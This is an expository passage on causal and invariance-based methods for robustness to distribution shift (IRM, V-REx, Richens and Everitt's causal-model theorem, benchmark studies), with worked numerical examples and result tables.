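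Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison of environments into a statistical procedure. It relies on the stable relationship between Y and its direct causes. Invariant causal prediction works as follows:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, predict Y from that subset by regression. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every environment.
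2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

The earlier example with a cause C and a symptom S shows how this works. As before, Y = C + N, and the noise terms N and M have variance 1. In the first environment, C has variance 1 and S = Y + M. In the second, C has variance 4 and S = 0.5Y + M.

| Features used | First environment: coefficients; error variance | Second environment: coefficients; error variance | Passes? |
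|---|---|---|---|
| None | none; 2 | none; 5 | No |
| C | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | Yes |
| S | 0.67; 0.67 | 1.11; 2.22 | No |
| C and S | 0.5 and 0.5; 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4; 0.8 | No |

Only the subset containing C alone passes, so the procedure reports C as a cause. If the variance of C had stayed at 1, the distribution of Y would have been the same in both environments. The empty subset would then have passed too, and the procedure would have reported nothing, because the empty subset contains no features. With data from a single environment, the procedure always reports nothing, apart from chance errors.

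This caution limits the risk of reporting a false cause. The procedure can make that error only if it rejects the true set of causes. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the probability of reporting any false cause is therefore also at most 5%, however many subsets the procedure tests.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with experiments in which biologists disabled individual yeast genes. The activity of one gene varied much more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, but its relationship to the activity of a second gene did not change significantly. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause.

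The method makes demanding assumptions. The mechanism of Y, including the amount of noise in it, must be the same in every environment, and in the main version of the method no unrecorded variable may influence Y. The features must also be meaningful quantities rather than pixels, and there cannot be many of them, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, and twenty features give about a million.

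The ice cream example violates these assumptions. Shorts do not pass the test, since 0.74 differs from 0.26, and the empty subset will normally fail too, because people buy more ice cream in a sunnier town. If every subset fails, the developer learns that something is missing but gets no predictor. If the data did include the weather, the method would find it, but so would ERM, since shorts add nothing once the weather is known. Comparing environments therefore does little for Krueger and Kirk's example. It is more useful when the data include both the causes of the label and symptoms whose mechanisms vary, because ERM would use those symptoms.

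### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) extends the idea to images and other data without meaningful columns. It does not choose among given features but trains a network to compute new ones. Write Φ for the part of the network that computes the features, w for the last layer, and R_e for the risk in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that

minimise R₁(w ∘ Φ) + R₂(w ∘ Φ) + …, provided that w is the best possible last layer for Φ in every training environment.

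ERM minimises much the same sum without the condition. The condition excludes features like S, for which each environment would prefer a different weight.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step of training. The practical version therefore fixes the last layer as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

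If the slope is not zero, scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment. The predictor C has a slope of zero in both environments of the table above, so it incurs no penalty. The average of C and S, the best predictor in the first environment, has a slope of zero there but −1.375 in the second, where scaling it up would reduce the error. Its penalty is 1.89 × λ. The setting λ determines how much accuracy the developer gives up for stability.

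Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the noise in Y to vary between environments and the stable and unstable features to be mixed together in the raw data. But the expected value of Y given its causes must stay the same everywhere, and the training environments must differ enough. For linear models with d inputs and a representation of r dimensions, *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that stability across the training environments carries over to new ones if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments. With 100 inputs and 10 dimensions, that means more than 100 environments. The paper calls this requirement pessimistic, reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, and gives no corresponding theorem for nonlinear networks.

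Its best-known experiment uses Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The researchers flip a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

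| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relies on colour and does far worse than guessing when the correlation reverses. IRM comes close to the network trained without colour, even though its training data did not specify which feature to ignore. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and this difference was enough for IRM to learn to rely less on colour.

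### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a simpler signal, the difference in risk between environments. The error rates of two simple rules on Colored MNIST show how it works:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Go by shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

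The colour rule has the lower average error in training, so ERM selects it. It also has the lower worst-case error in training, so Group DRO, which minimises that error, would select it too. But the rule's error is twice as high in the first environment as in the second, which suggests that it may be much higher in other environments.

V-REx, one version of risk extrapolation, minimises the sum of the risks plus β times their variance. With error rates as the risks, the colour rule scores 0.3 + 0.0025β and the shape rule scores 0.5, so V-REx switches to the shape rule when β exceeds 80. Another version, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted combination of the risks, where some weights may be negative. For the colour rule, a weight of 2 on the first environment and −1 on the second gives 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which is the error the rule would have in an imaginary environment where colour agreed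 with the label in 70% of cases.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx achieved a test accuracy of 68.7%, about the same as IRM, while minimising the worst training risk achieved only 22.3%. Another experiment added covariate shift to the change in colour correlation by also varying the mix of digits or shades across the training environments. In a random search of 340 settings at selected high levels of imbalance, IRM never did better than guessing, and V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of the settings, depending on the kind of imbalance.

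Risk extrapolation assumes that later changes will resemble the differences between the training environments, though they may be larger. It also works poorly if some environments are inherently harder than others. If one hospital's labels are noisier, the only way to equalise the risks is to predict worse in the others. A wrong forecast can also have equal risks across environments. In the ice cream example, a forecast of 0.50 has a mean squared error of 0.25 in both towns, so V-REx would produce the same wrong forecast as ERM.

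### How many environments are enough

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derived exact conditions under which invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best stable predictor in a simple model. Some features in the model have the same relationship to the label everywhere. Others, called environmental features, have an average for each label that changes between environments. The classifier receives only a mixture of the two kinds. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest training risk always uses environmental features.

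Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. In one hospital, a feature u averages 2y and a feature v averages y. In a second hospital, u averages y and v averages 2y. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3y in both hospitals. If the noise in each feature is independent and has variance 1, the sign of the sum gives the wrong label in only 1.7% of cases in either hospital, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) does not rule it out. In a third hospital, where u averages −2y and v averages −y, the same rule is wrong in 98.3% of cases. Training data from the third hospital would have shown that the sum is not stable either, in line with the requirement of three environments for two environmental features. Photographs may have thousands of such features, but few collections have thousands of labelled environments.

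For nonlinear networks, more environments do not necessarily help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on cases resembling the training data and all features on other cases. Its training penalty is almost zero, but in environments far enough from the training ones it behaves like the ERM solution, and if the correlations reverse there, it is wrong in almost every case. Their theorem shows that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. They conclude that IRM can be trusted only where the training environments roughly cover the new one, and that ERM should do about as well there.

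*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM also fails on some variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and the digit's shape is the unstable one.

### ERM holds its own

Two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, also built DomainBed (2020), a suite of tests that compares methods under equal conditions. It holds out each environment in turn as the test environment and averages the results. In its most common form, developers may choose settings such as λ only by their results in the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method reliably beat ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* added V-REx to the comparison on four of the data sets:

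| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

VLCS combines several collections of photographs. PACS and OfficeHome mix photographs with other kinds of picture, such as drawings. The three methods perform about equally well on each, but these collections may not contain the changes the methods are meant to handle.

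The results on Colored MNIST are more damaging. A classifier that ignored colour could reach about 75% accuracy in every environment, yet IRM and V-REx did no better than ERM, even though this task had provided the original evidence for them. The way the settings were chosen is probably the reason. In the original experiment, ERM was 17 percentage points more accurate than IRM in the training environments, so a developer who goes by accuracy there will choose settings that let the network use colour. The risk extrapolation paper labels some of its own earlier Colored MNIST results as tuned on the test set, and it took its settings from the IRM experiment. The methods can therefore find the stable feature, but a developer needs another way to decide how heavily to penalise instability.

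### Which invariance, and whether anyone can compute it

Another possible reason for disappointing results is that a method may look for the wrong kind of stability. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three kinds, each suited to a different causal structure:

- If the label produces the features, the distribution of the features given the label should be stable.
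- If the features influence the label and a hidden variable affects the features, the distribution of the label given the features should be stable.
- If a hidden variable affects both the label and some of its effects, the overall distribution of the learned features should be stable.

IRM and invariant causal prediction search for the second kind of stability. In the earlier flu example, they would reject fever as a feature because the probability of flu given a fever differs between summer and winter. A method that searched for the first kind would keep fever.

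Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly the learned features violate each condition and gradually concentrates on the one the features can satisfy while still predicting well. They report better results than methods with a fixed condition on Colored MNIST, and the best accuracy so far on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. These gains suggest that ERM's rivals may not remain tied with it. However, the theory assumes that one of the three structures applies to the whole data set, whereas their motivating example is a hospital whose records contain all three.

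Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask whether a stable relationship can be too hard to compute even when the data identify it. They construct problems, with as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds the stable combination of features from a moderate number of cases. Any fast algorithm that found this combination could also find a weak signal spread over a few unknown features among many, which they assume no fast algorithm can do. This assumption resembles well-known conjectures, but they do not claim it follows from them.

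The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the constructed problems, the spurious part is a single feature that is easy to detect, and the only hard part is finding the stable signal. ERM would have the same difficulty with data from just one environment. The theorem therefore shows that comparing environments does not make a hard prediction problem easy, but it does not show that spurious correlations are especially hard to remove.

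Zhou and colleagues' statistical results are of more practical use. In a simplified linear setting, they find that the most important factor is how differently the environments affect the spurious features, and that the number of environments matters less. If this difference is half as large, the developer needs four times as many cases. If it is zero, the stable features may be impossible to identify with any amount of data. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones. As a rough check, they suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, taking the gap between the highest and lowest values, and finding the median gap across features. A small median suggests that the environments may be too similar. Even when the median is large, the environments may barely change some combinations of features, so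 the stable features may still be hard to identify.

### Inferring the environment from context

The methods described so far look for one rule that works in every environment. A model can instead infer which environment it is in and adjust its predictions. In *Context is Environment* (2023), Gupta and colleagues propose doing this by giving a network unlabelled cases from the same environment along with the case it has to classify. They compare this to the way a language model adapts to its prompt.

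The ice cream example shows what such a model could gain. In a simple version, the model also sees whether ice cream sold on a few other shorts days in the same town. Towns A and B are equally likely at first. The probability of no sale on a shorts day is 0.26 in A and 0.74 in B, so each shorts day without a sale multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 2.8, and each one with a sale divides them by the same factor. The forecast is then an average of 0.74 and 0.26, the probabilities of a sale in A and B, weighted by the probability of each town.

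| Other shorts days from town B | Probability that the town is B | Forecast (true rate 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One, without a sale | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Four, one with a sale | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Eight, two with a sale | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Unlabelled days, which Gupta and colleagues use, also help, but more slowly. Suppose people wear shorts on half of all days in town A and a third in town B. Observing thirty days, with shorts worn on ten of them, would lower the forecast to about 0.33.

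This answers part of Krueger and Kirk's argument, because ordinary ERM can learn the adjustment by using the other days as extra features. The training data must still keep cases from the same environment together, and this grouping takes the place of an environment label. Text often comes grouped this way, unlike a shuffled table, because the sentences of a document share an author and a subject.

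The model can also adapt only within the range of what it has learned. If its training data came from towns A and B alone, the calculation above cannot produce a forecast below 0.26. In a town where a new tax has cut sales on shorts days to 5%, the forecast would settle near 0.26 no matter how many days of data the model received.

Context is least useful immediately after an abrupt change. In a new town, the model has no data from other days there, so its first forecast is 0.50, the same as the pooled model's. If the change happens in a town the model already has data on, the first forecast is even worse. Suppose the model has data from eight shorts days in town A, six of them with a sale, and the town's climate then switches overnight to that of town B. The model forecasts 0.73 for the next shorts day, when the true rate is 0.26. Its error is 0.47, about twice the pooled model's.

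The forecast then takes about eight more shorts days, on average, to return to 0.50 as the new evidence cancels the old. A network trained on data that included sudden switches could learn to discount older days sooner. Its first forecast after the switch would still depend on days from before it, unless some feature of the new day revealed the change.

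## Whether coping with many changes requires a causal model

A classifier that infers its environment from recent cases makes errors for a while after a sudden change. It could avoid these errors if it were told of the change, for example that every thermometer in the hospital now reads high, and could work out the consequences. Richens and Everitt proved that any system able to do this for a wide enough range of changes must contain an approximate causal model. Both the causal school and defenders of deep learning can cite this theorem. It shows that such systems need causal models, but it holds for every architecture and training method, so nobody has to build the model by hand.

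### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns a system that makes a decision, such as predicting a label, from some features. A utility function scores the result, for instance 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest expected utility that any rule using the same features could achieve. The system also receives a description of the shift, so it can follow a different rule, or policy, for each shift.

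The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value v to f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing a thermometer at "high", adding two degrees to every reading, and swapping "yes" and "no". A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities.

If a system's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, then for almost all decision problems that meet the conditions discussed below, its policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. The errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the graph and the probabilities are exact when δ is zero. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable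 that changes the spread of another but never the expected utility.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to compute low-regret policies for these shifts and for any other utility function defined on the same variables.

Here, a system "contains" a causal model if an observer could reconstruct the model from the system's decisions. The system need not store anything that looks like a graph, so a giant lookup table with the best decision for every shift would qualify.

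### Reading a causal model from a classifier's decisions

The proof is a procedure for this reconstruction, and the earlier flu example shows how it works. In the winter outbreak, 10% of patients have flu. The thermometer reads high for 90% of patients with flu and 5% of the others, so the probability of flu is 67% after a high reading and 1.2% after a normal one. As with the barometer, more than one causal model fits these figures. Flu might cause high readings, or high readings might cause flu.

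Now suppose the thermometer sticks and reads high for everyone. If flu causes high readings, 10% of patients still have flu, and the best prediction is "no flu". If high readings caused flu, 67% would have it, and the best prediction would be "flu". If the classifier is given this information about the fault, an observer can tell from its predictions alone which causal model its behaviour fits.

To recover the probabilities as well, the observer varies a mixture:

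1. Choose an intervention to study, here the stuck thermometer, and note the classifier's decision, "no flu".
2. Choose a second intervention that makes a different decision best, here a stuck thermometer combined with giving the patient flu.
3. Apply the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Vary q to find the value q* at which the decision switches.
4. Solve for the unknown probability.

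Let p be the probability of flu when the thermometer is stuck on high. In the mixture, the probability of flu is q × p + (1 − q). The best decision switches when this equals one half. If q* is the value of q at that point, then p = 1 − 1/(2q*). For a classifier that switches at q* = 0.556, the implied p is 0.10. If the decision in step 1 is "flu", the observer mixes in patients without flu instead, and the formula becomes p = 1/(2q*).

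| Causal model | Reading stuck on high: q*, then p | Reading stuck on normal: q*, then p |
|---|---|---|
| Flu causes high readings | 0.556, 10% | 0.556, 10% |
| High readings cause flu | 0.75, 67% | 0.506, 1.2% |

In the first row, p is the same whether the thermometer sticks on high or on normal, so the reading does not influence flu. Another mixture of cases measures how flu influences the reading. In a share q of cases, the patient has flu and the thermometer works. In the rest, the patient is healthy but the thermometer is stuck on high. Given a high reading, the classifier should switch from "no flu" to "flu" once q passes q* = 0.526, so the probability that flu produces a high reading is (1 − q*)/q* = 0.90.

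With more variables, the observer first recovers the mechanisms of those that directly affect the utility, then the mechanisms of their causes, and so on. The observer can recover the mechanisms of hidden variables this way too, despite seeing only decisions. But the observer must know the utility function and which variables exist, and must be able to specify interventions on all of them.

If the classifier is allowed a regret of up to five percentage points, meaning its accuracy can be that far below the best rule's, it can switch anywhere between 0.528 and 0.583, and the observer's estimate of p can fall anywhere between 5% and 14%. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish 10% from 67%, but not to detect a link that raises the probability of flu from 10% to 11%. Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out any link it cannot confirm, so the graph may lack weak links but contains no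 false ones.

They tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. One variable influenced the other, in a direction chosen at random. In their medical illustration, the variables are two diseases that doctors can cure but not observe, and the decision is whether to give a painkiller. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

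In their simulation, Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision themselves rather than training a network, and had the simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret bound. The result shows that the reconstruction tolerates fairly large errors in a very small problem, but not that trained systems achieve low regret.

### Which classifiers meet the conditions

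The theorem requires that the decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. Most classifiers meet this condition, at least until people act on their predictions.

It also requires that the best policy depend on how the variables are distributed, so something relevant must be hidden from the system. A system with access to everything relevant could always follow the same policy, without any information about how the variables arise. Classifiers normally meet this condition too, because they are not given the label they have to predict.

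A greater obstacle is that the system in the theorem receives a description of the shift, while an ordinary classifier receives only the features. Richens and Everitt argue that this does not limit the theorem, because a system that can cope without a description could also cope when given one, by ignoring it. The argument is valid, but a classifier whose rule stays fixed after training cannot cope without a description. In the flu example, a stuck thermometer gives every patient a high reading, so a fixed rule gives everyone the same label. If that label is "no flu", it is wrong for every patient in a mixture where all of them have flu, and if it is "flu", it is wrong for every patient in a mixture where none do. Only a system that infers the shift from further data could keep its regret low without a description.

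The range of shifts is the most demanding condition. Richens and Everitt note that mixtures of interventions can produce any joint distribution of the variables. A real classifier encounters far fewer changes. Richens and Everitt expect that a system robust to a smaller family of shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they leave the question of how much to future work.

A classifier can cope with some families of changes without any information about causal direction. Under covariate shift, as when a hospital begins to admit more patients with high readings and fewer with normal ones, a classifier that has learned the probability of flu given each reading remains optimal, whether flu causes high readings or the reverse. This contradicts the claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that every guarantee outside the training distribution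 requires causal structure.

People who adapt to changes that are described to them come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to assess these patients without first experimenting on them.

A language model can also be told about a shift. Richens and Everitt imagine a medical assistant trained on records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A user then says they take painkillers all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. In the records, taking a painkiller is evidence of illness on that day, but for this user it is not. Good advice would show that the assistant can handle this one shift, but the theorem applies only to a system that can handle all of them.

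### Actions, goals and memory

Later work relaxes several of these conditions, mostly for agents (systems that choose actions to achieve goals). In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the theorem to decisions that affect the environment, such as those of a factory robot that moves tools and transforms products. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's policies are enough to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. Their procedure for extracting the causal model relies on optimal policies.

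Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goal instead of the environment in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent sees the full state of the environment, and each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent receives goals made up of steps to complete in order, and its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers prove that one can approximately infer these probabilities from the agent's choices.

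Their proof resembles the search for q*. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent succeeds if it turns left first and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pulls, or if it turns right first and the door opens more than k times. A competent agent's first move shows which outcome is more likely. If the agent switches from right to left as k rises past about 30, the probability that a pull opens the door is about 0.3.

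For a true probability P and goals of up to n steps, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.3 and an agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, this is 0.09 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.03 for goals of up to 1,001 steps. So even a fairly unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

This result is little help with classifiers, because an ordinary classifier makes a single immediate decision about each case, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not contain such a model. The environment they study also never changes, so the agent's model describes the present mechanisms and may not show what would happen if one were replaced.

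Three papers from 2026 weaken the requirements further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to act at random and to see only part of their environment, and requires competence at far fewer goals. For agents that act at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent in the lever example that tosses a coin for its first move and then pulls the lever 100 times succeeds half the time, whatever the probability that the door opens.

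*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. This is closer to how developers evaluate trained systems, but it guarantees only that the model is accurate on average. Such an agent's choices reveal the effects of its actions, which belong to Pearl's second level, but generally not the answers to counterfactual questions. They also may not reveal how two parts of the same state influence each other, such as flu and a fever on the same day. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

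In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that gets no description of the shift and must infer its environment from its own history alone. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memories in each. The more the wrong action hurts performance, relative to how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance, the more the memories must differ.

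Suppose the thermometers in one hospital ward work, and a high reading there means a 67% probability of flu. In another ward, they are stuck on high, and the probability is 10%. A classifier that uses only the current patient's data cannot give the best prediction in both wards, but one that also uses earlier readings can, because an unbroken run of high readings points to a fault.

A system can remember which ward it is in without having a causal model of the ward. Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions to recover the effects of actions from the system's memory. One is that the memory is sufficient to predict how well each action would do on additional goals that test that action's immediate effects.

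*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead handles unknown shifts by starting with an explicit causal model. It represents shifts as interventions on the model and updates the probabilities of the possible shifts and hidden states together as evidence arrives. The paper proves that the resulting planning problem keeps the mathematical structure that standard methods rely on. A causal model can therefore help even when the system isn't told about a shift, provided the system can gather evidence about it.

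### What each side can claim

The causal school can now also use its results on what data can reveal about causes to show limits on which shifts a system can learn to handle. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new environments as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. In the flu example, readings and diagnoses from one winter are not enough to solve it.

A few unlabelled cases from after a known shift may be enough to tell which way causation runs. Suppose an outside event, such as the arrival of infected travellers, raises the share of patients with flu from 10% to 20%. If flu causes high readings, the share of patients with high readings rises from 13.5% to 22%. If high readings cause flu, that share stays at 13.5%.

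The theorem gives defenders of deep learning an argument that causal models can arise without anyone designing them. If a network trained by ERM on many described shifts reached low regret on the whole family of shifts, it would have to contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt conclude that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but they point out that the incentive does not guarantee success. The theorem does not show whether ERM reaches low regret, so that has to be tested in experiments with trained networks.

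The robust system in the theorem uses every informative feature, including those that are not causes, and relies on causal knowledge to decide how. In the earlier example with a cause C and a symptom S, using C alone minimised the worst-case error. But low regret requires a system to do nearly as well as possible in each environment. Where the symptom's mechanism is unchanged, the system must therefore use S as well, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.5. If the symptom's link to the label reverses and the system is told, it can reverse the sign of S and still achieve an error of 0.5. It should ignore S only when S has become uninformative.

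The theorem also does not show that a developer needs a causal model before a change if new labels arrive quickly afterwards. A developer who could retrain a classifier on plenty of labelled cases after every shift would also achieve low regret. The classifiers' policies across all the shifts would together determine the causal model, but the information would come from the new data, and no single classifier would have to contain it. Richens and Everitt therefore apply their conclusion about agents to systems that adapt without retraining.

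## Whether standard tests contain the changes that break classifiers

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about systems that cope with a vast range of changes. The evidence on ordinary classifiers comes from a much narrower range, the changes in public benchmarks that test a classifier in a new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no specialised method reliably beats ERM on these benchmarks. But if the benchmarks contain only mild changes, a classifier can do well on them while relying on a feature that would ruin its predictions after a severe change.

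### Accuracy on the line

In the best-known study of benchmarks, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. For each benchmark, they plotted every model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy in a new environment. They used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the points usually lay close to a rising straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation the line accounts for.

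| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Camera traps in other places | 66 | 0.881 |

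The models lost accuracy in the new environments, but their ranking hardly changed. Tuning a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data only moved it along the line relating accuracy in the original environment to accuracy in the new one. Earlier theory limited how far a model's accuracy could change between two environments, but within that limit, two models that were equally accurate in one environment could differ widely in the other.

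Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare, because the line almost never sloped downwards. Such a correlation would produce a downward slope, since the networks that relied on it most would be the most accurate in distribution and the least accurate elsewhere.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. Classifiers must detect tumours in images from a hospital that is absent from their training data and prepares its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy in distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

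### How far a correlation must weaken

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They argue that most benchmarks are "misspecified" as tests of robustness to spurious correlations because they leave out the changes that would make those correlations harmful. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a sound test requires the spurious correlation to reverse in the new environment, or its signal to become weak enough relative to the noise.

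In a small example, the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. A core feature Z equals y plus noise, and a spurious feature S equals k × y plus noise, with k = 1 during training. The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. A classifier predicts y as the sign of Z + wS, where w is the weight it gives the spurious feature.

1. The sum Z + wS averages (1 + wk) × y, and its noise has a standard deviation of √(1 + w²).
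2. The accuracy is therefore Φ((1 + wk) / √(1 + w²)), where Φ(t) is the share of the normal curve below t standard deviations.
3. In training, the best weight is w = 1, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.41) = 92.1%. A classifier that ignores S has w = 0 and an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%.
4. After the change, the classifier with w = 1 does worse than the one that ignores S if (1 + k) / √2 is less than 1, which means k below 0.41.

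The correlation only has to lose about three-fifths of its strength. It does not have to reverse, just as in the earlier example with squared error. The loss would have to be about three-quarters if S had been three times as strong as Z in training, and just over half if S had been half as strong as Z.

| Strength of the spurious link, k | Accuracy with w = 0 | Accuracy with w = 0.5 | Accuracy with w = 1 |
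|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

The table also shows when classifiers that differ only in w form a downward slope. If the link has vanished or reversed, every increase in w up to 1 raises accuracy in distribution and lowers it in the new environment. If the link has only weakened, accuracy in the new environment rises until w equals k and then falls.

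Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still showed accuracy on the line and only a few met their conditions. Stanford HAI's account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), names CivilComments, a collection of online comments, as a case where spurious correlations are a concern. Colored MNIST is built to meet the condition, since the link between colour and label reverses in its test environment. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

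Stanford HAI also describes a classifier that was meant to detect collapsed lungs but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The classifier would score well on a test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, but it would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified, however, because networks also differ in how well they detect the core feature. Suppose that a better network detects it twice as strongly, so that Z = 2y plus noise, and that each network gives S the weight that is best in training. If the spurious link then vanishes, the weaker network's accuracy falls from 92.1% to 76.0% and the better one's from 98.7% to 96.3%, so a line through the two points slopes upwards. Without S, the networks would have scored 84.1% and 97.7% in the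 new environment, so the spurious correlation harmed both. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line may therefore still contain a severe change, because the pattern depends on which models the researchers compare.

### Which models the studies compared

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) suspected in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies had compared the wrong models. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their original training seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. They trained another 24,000 with a method that rewards classifiers for relying on different features from each other.

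For most of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, at least beyond a certain point. The decline was easier to see among the deliberately varied classifiers, because the ordinary ones spanned only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. The decline disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers after ten passes and pooled all ten networks. These classifiers formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital, as an earlier study had reported.

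They found inverse patterns in four of five other data sets. One was Waterbirds, which its makers designed to contain a spurious correlation. Another was a collection of scientific preprint abstracts that nobody had designed to contain a reversal. A classifier must sort these abstracts into 172 subjects after training on abstracts from a different period.

These results also weaken the evidence from studies that choose models by their in-distribution accuracy. If accuracy in the new environment peaks early in training, selecting models this way discards the best one before it is tested there. Nastl and Hardt chose their settings this way, so they compared the accuracy developers can expect from current practice rather than the best accuracy each set of features allows.

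The way a classifier learns can also make its accuracy under a distribution shift differ from what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. A generative classifier learns which features each label produces, P(X | Y), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares generative classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks, with settings chosen only by in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy.

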